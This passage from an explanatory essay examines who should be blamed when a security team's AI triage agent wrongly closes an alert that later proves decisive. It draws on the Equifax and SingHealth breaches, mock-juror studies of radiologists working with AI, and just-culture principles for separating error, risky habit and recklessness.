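Suppose 340 alerts were closed in the past three months with the program's approved status given as a reason. Reinvestigating them at ten minutes each would take about 57 hours. Investigators could start with administrators' machines and with any installation made while the laptop's owner was away. The AI should not close this kind of alert until they finish.

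#### Why such cases may stay hidden

No widely known breach seems to have been publicly traced to an AI triage agent that closed the decisive alert, though one could easily have happened. A company has to find the old alert before it can report it, and may have deleted the logs by then. Breach notices usually cover what data customers lost, not how the SOC handled a ticket. Companies often investigate through their lawyers to keep the findings confidential, and neither the company nor the vendor gains much from publishing the agent's mistake.

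Even official accounts leave out a lot. The published version of the Capita decision omits the number of alerts the SOC received and several passages from a report on its performance. Singapore's government published the findings of an inquiry into a breach at the healthcare group SingHealth but kept a fuller version classified. If either organisation had used an AI triage agent, readers might not be able to tell from these documents how often it was wrong.

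The lack of a public case is therefore poor evidence that AI triage is safe. It also means most lessons about individual blame come from breaches in which people misjudged the evidence without AI assistance.

### Naming one person

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, lost the personal data of well over 100 million people in 2017. That March, the Department of Homeland Security had warned it about a flaw in Apache Struts, software behind a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. Nobody applied the fix to that site. Richard Smith, the former chief executive, told Congress that the human error was one person's failure to pass on the instruction to apply it. He also acknowledged that a later scan had failed to find the flaw, as IAPP's *Equifax CEO testifies a single employee caused the breach* reports.

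A congressional committee later identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior executive whom Equifax had dismissed the day before Smith testified. Payne called Smith's account a "gross simplification", according to Carrier Management (2018). An expired security certificate had also stopped a monitoring device from inspecting network traffic, so Equifax did not notice the data leaving. In the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Republican members called the breach "entirely preventable" and blamed the company.

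This case involved a missed software fix rather than a dismissed alert. But a process that depends on one person forwarding an email will eventually fail, and firing that person doesn't repair the process. Likewise, replacing the analyst who approved the 15:12 closure wouldn't stop the AI from accepting the next remote-access program.

#### What happened to staff after the SingHealth breach

The SingHealth inquiry gives the fullest public account of how an organisation punished individuals after a breach. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, attackers copied the personal data of 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister, from a database run by the company IHiS. They also took the medication records of about 160,000 people.

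Some IT administrators at IHiS noticed suspicious activity and followed it up, but the manager responsible for responding to security incidents delayed reporting it. Lim (2019), in *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*, quotes the inquiry's explanation that the manager expected "additional pressure" once senior management knew, and feared that a false alarm would reflect badly on the team. The manager also thought that staff should escalate an incident only after confirming it.

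SingHealth's own information security officer heard in mid-June about repeated failed attempts to log in to the database but did not escalate them either. Out-Law News reports that Singapore's data protection regulator found the officer "wholly deferred" to the incident manager's assessment. An analyst who approves an AI's verdict without checking it defers in much the same way. Removing the AI would not solve this problem, because people also defer to human colleagues.

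A panel chaired by a member of the IHiS board then reviewed the staff. Singapore's Ministry of Health, in *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), describes the results:

| Person | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Incident response manager | Dismissed |
| Leader of the team that ran the Citrix servers | Dismissed |
| Information security officer | Demoted and moved to another role |
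| Two middle managers who supervised the dismissed staff | Financial penalty |
| IHiS chief executive and four other senior managers | Larger financial penalty |
| Three staff who had pursued the problem | Letters of commendation |

SingHealth's senior leaders also volunteered to take a financial penalty. The regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019).

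The penalties reached the top of the organisation, which is better than punishing only the person nearest the alert. But the inquiry also found that IHiS staff lacked adequate training and resources, and IHiS clarified its escalation criteria only after the attack. This makes it harder to decide how much of the mistake was the incident manager's own fault. The case for discipline is still stronger than it would be for one misread alert, because the panel found the manager negligent and in breach of orders, and the ministry stressed that the manager stayed passive after repeated alerts from staff.

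The panel also considered whether each person's action or inaction had contributed to the outcome. Under that test, two people who ignore similar warnings can get different punishments because a real attacker triggered only one of the warnings.

Dismissing someone who was afraid to report could also make the next person more afraid. The letters of commendation may help, and a SOC can go further by thanking analysts who escalate for good reasons and turn out to be wrong, because fear of embarrassment suppresses those reports.

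### How mock jurors judge people who work with AI

Outsiders may judge an analyst unfairly even if the SOC judges them fairly. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors would judge a security analyst, but researchers have tested how jurors would judge radiologists.

In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that spotted the problem, or an AI that also missed it. AZmed, a company that sells such AI, reports in its article *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had spotted the problem.

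The podcast Code & Cure explains that the radiologist fared better when the AI had also missed the finding than when the AI had caught it, but little better than with no AI. If the same holds for SOCs, an analyst who closes an alert that the AI correctly escalated would be treated most harshly. One who approves a wrong AI closure might be treated about the same as an analyst who missed the attack without any AI.

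AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which made them less harsh towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. A SOC that has measured its agent's error rates could therefore help its analysts by keeping those figures with the incident record.

A later experiment tested whether an independent check affects how people judge a radiologist who misses a finding. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. With one reading, 74.7% of participants sided against the radiologist, compared with 52.9% with two. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*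 describes the design, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the results.

The experiment suggests that people forgive a wrong decision more readily if the reviewer formed an independent view first. AuntMinnie describes the result as a penalty for doctors who seem to rubber-stamp an AI's finding, but the experiment doesn't test that, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. A time-stamped note that an analyst wrote before opening the AI's card could be similar evidence of an independent view.

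These findings apply only loosely to security analysts. The participants in Bernstein's study were members of the public who read short invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, and they deliberate together. A radiologist's duty to a patient is more obvious than an analyst's duty to each of 600 closures. Most analysts will face a manager or an HR panel rather than a jury.

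### Separating error, risky habit and recklessness

In a blameless review, investigators assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that led them to a bad decision. Software companies such as Etsy and Google popularised it for investigating outages. The aim is to get honest accounts from people who might otherwise protect themselves.

"Just culture", an older idea from aviation and medicine, adds rules about when discipline is appropriate. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a version that sorts behaviour into three categories, regardless of how severe the outcome was. Managers should support a person who made an honest error, coach one who drifted into a risky habit without recognising the danger, and discipline one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

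For the 15:12 closure, the evidence could point to any of these:

| What investigators find | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst opened the staff calendar but misread the dates | Error | Support the analyst and make the dates clearer |
| The analyst relied on the AI's card, as colleagues did at that pace | Risky habit | Coach the whole team and shorten the queue |
| The analyst had time to check, skipped it and recorded a check they knew they hadn't made | Recklessness | Discipline the analyst |

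Even a false record needs some investigation. If the form filled in "log checked" automatically, or managers rejected any ticket without those words, the people who designed the form or enforced that rule share responsibility for the false record.

#### Whether this excuses negligence

Just culture reserves discipline for people who deserve it. European aviation law, for instance, protects staff who report mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence or deliberate violations. But some companies could well use "blameless" to mean that nobody will answer for a breach, and a customer whose data is for sale may understand it that way.

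Supporters also argue that organisations that punish honest mistakes learn less about their own failures. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, controllers filed many times more reports. This is good evidence that people report more when they feel safe doing so, but it doesn't prove that aviation became safer as a result. There is little direct evidence from SOCs.

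A harder objection is that an analyst can pass the substitution test while following a bad practice that all the analysts share. If they all approve closures from the card alone, the test can only show that the analyst was no worse than the others. Investigators then have to find out who knew about the habit and had the power to stop it.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argues that it matters who decides where acceptable behaviour ends. A SOC manager who set a quota of 600 closures should not decide whether spending 48 seconds on an alert was reckless. Someone from outside the SOC should lead the fact-finding, and a separate panel should handle any discipline. The company can promise that investigators won't recommend punishments, but it can't promise that a court will never see what people told the investigators.

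#### Judging the 600 closures

Suppose the access log shows that the analyst opened original records for 14 of the 600 closures. Colleagues on similar shifts opened records for between 9 and 22. The analyst's note on the 15:12 ticket reads "Accepted the AI's verdict. Opened no records", which is accurate. In the blind test, 13 of 20 analysts approved the same closure at the same pace.

On this evidence, the analyst had a risky habit that the rest of the team shared. The other 586 unchecked approvals came from the same habit, including the 585 that caused no known harm. If the company wouldn't have disciplined the analyst for those, it has no good reason to discipline them for the one that an intruder happened to exploit. The whole team, including the analyst, should get coaching.

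The same three categories apply to managers. Suppose the SOC manager reported the overload and the average review time to the CISO two months in a row. The CISO asked the chief operating officer for more staff, but the chief operating officer neither replied nor accepted the risk in writing. The manager and the CISO raised the problem, but they still have to explain why the dashboard counted these approvals as human review. The chief operating officer knew that analysts had 48 seconds for a two-minute check and left the arrangement in place for two months. The panel should consider whether the chief operating officer was reckless before it considers whether the analyst was.
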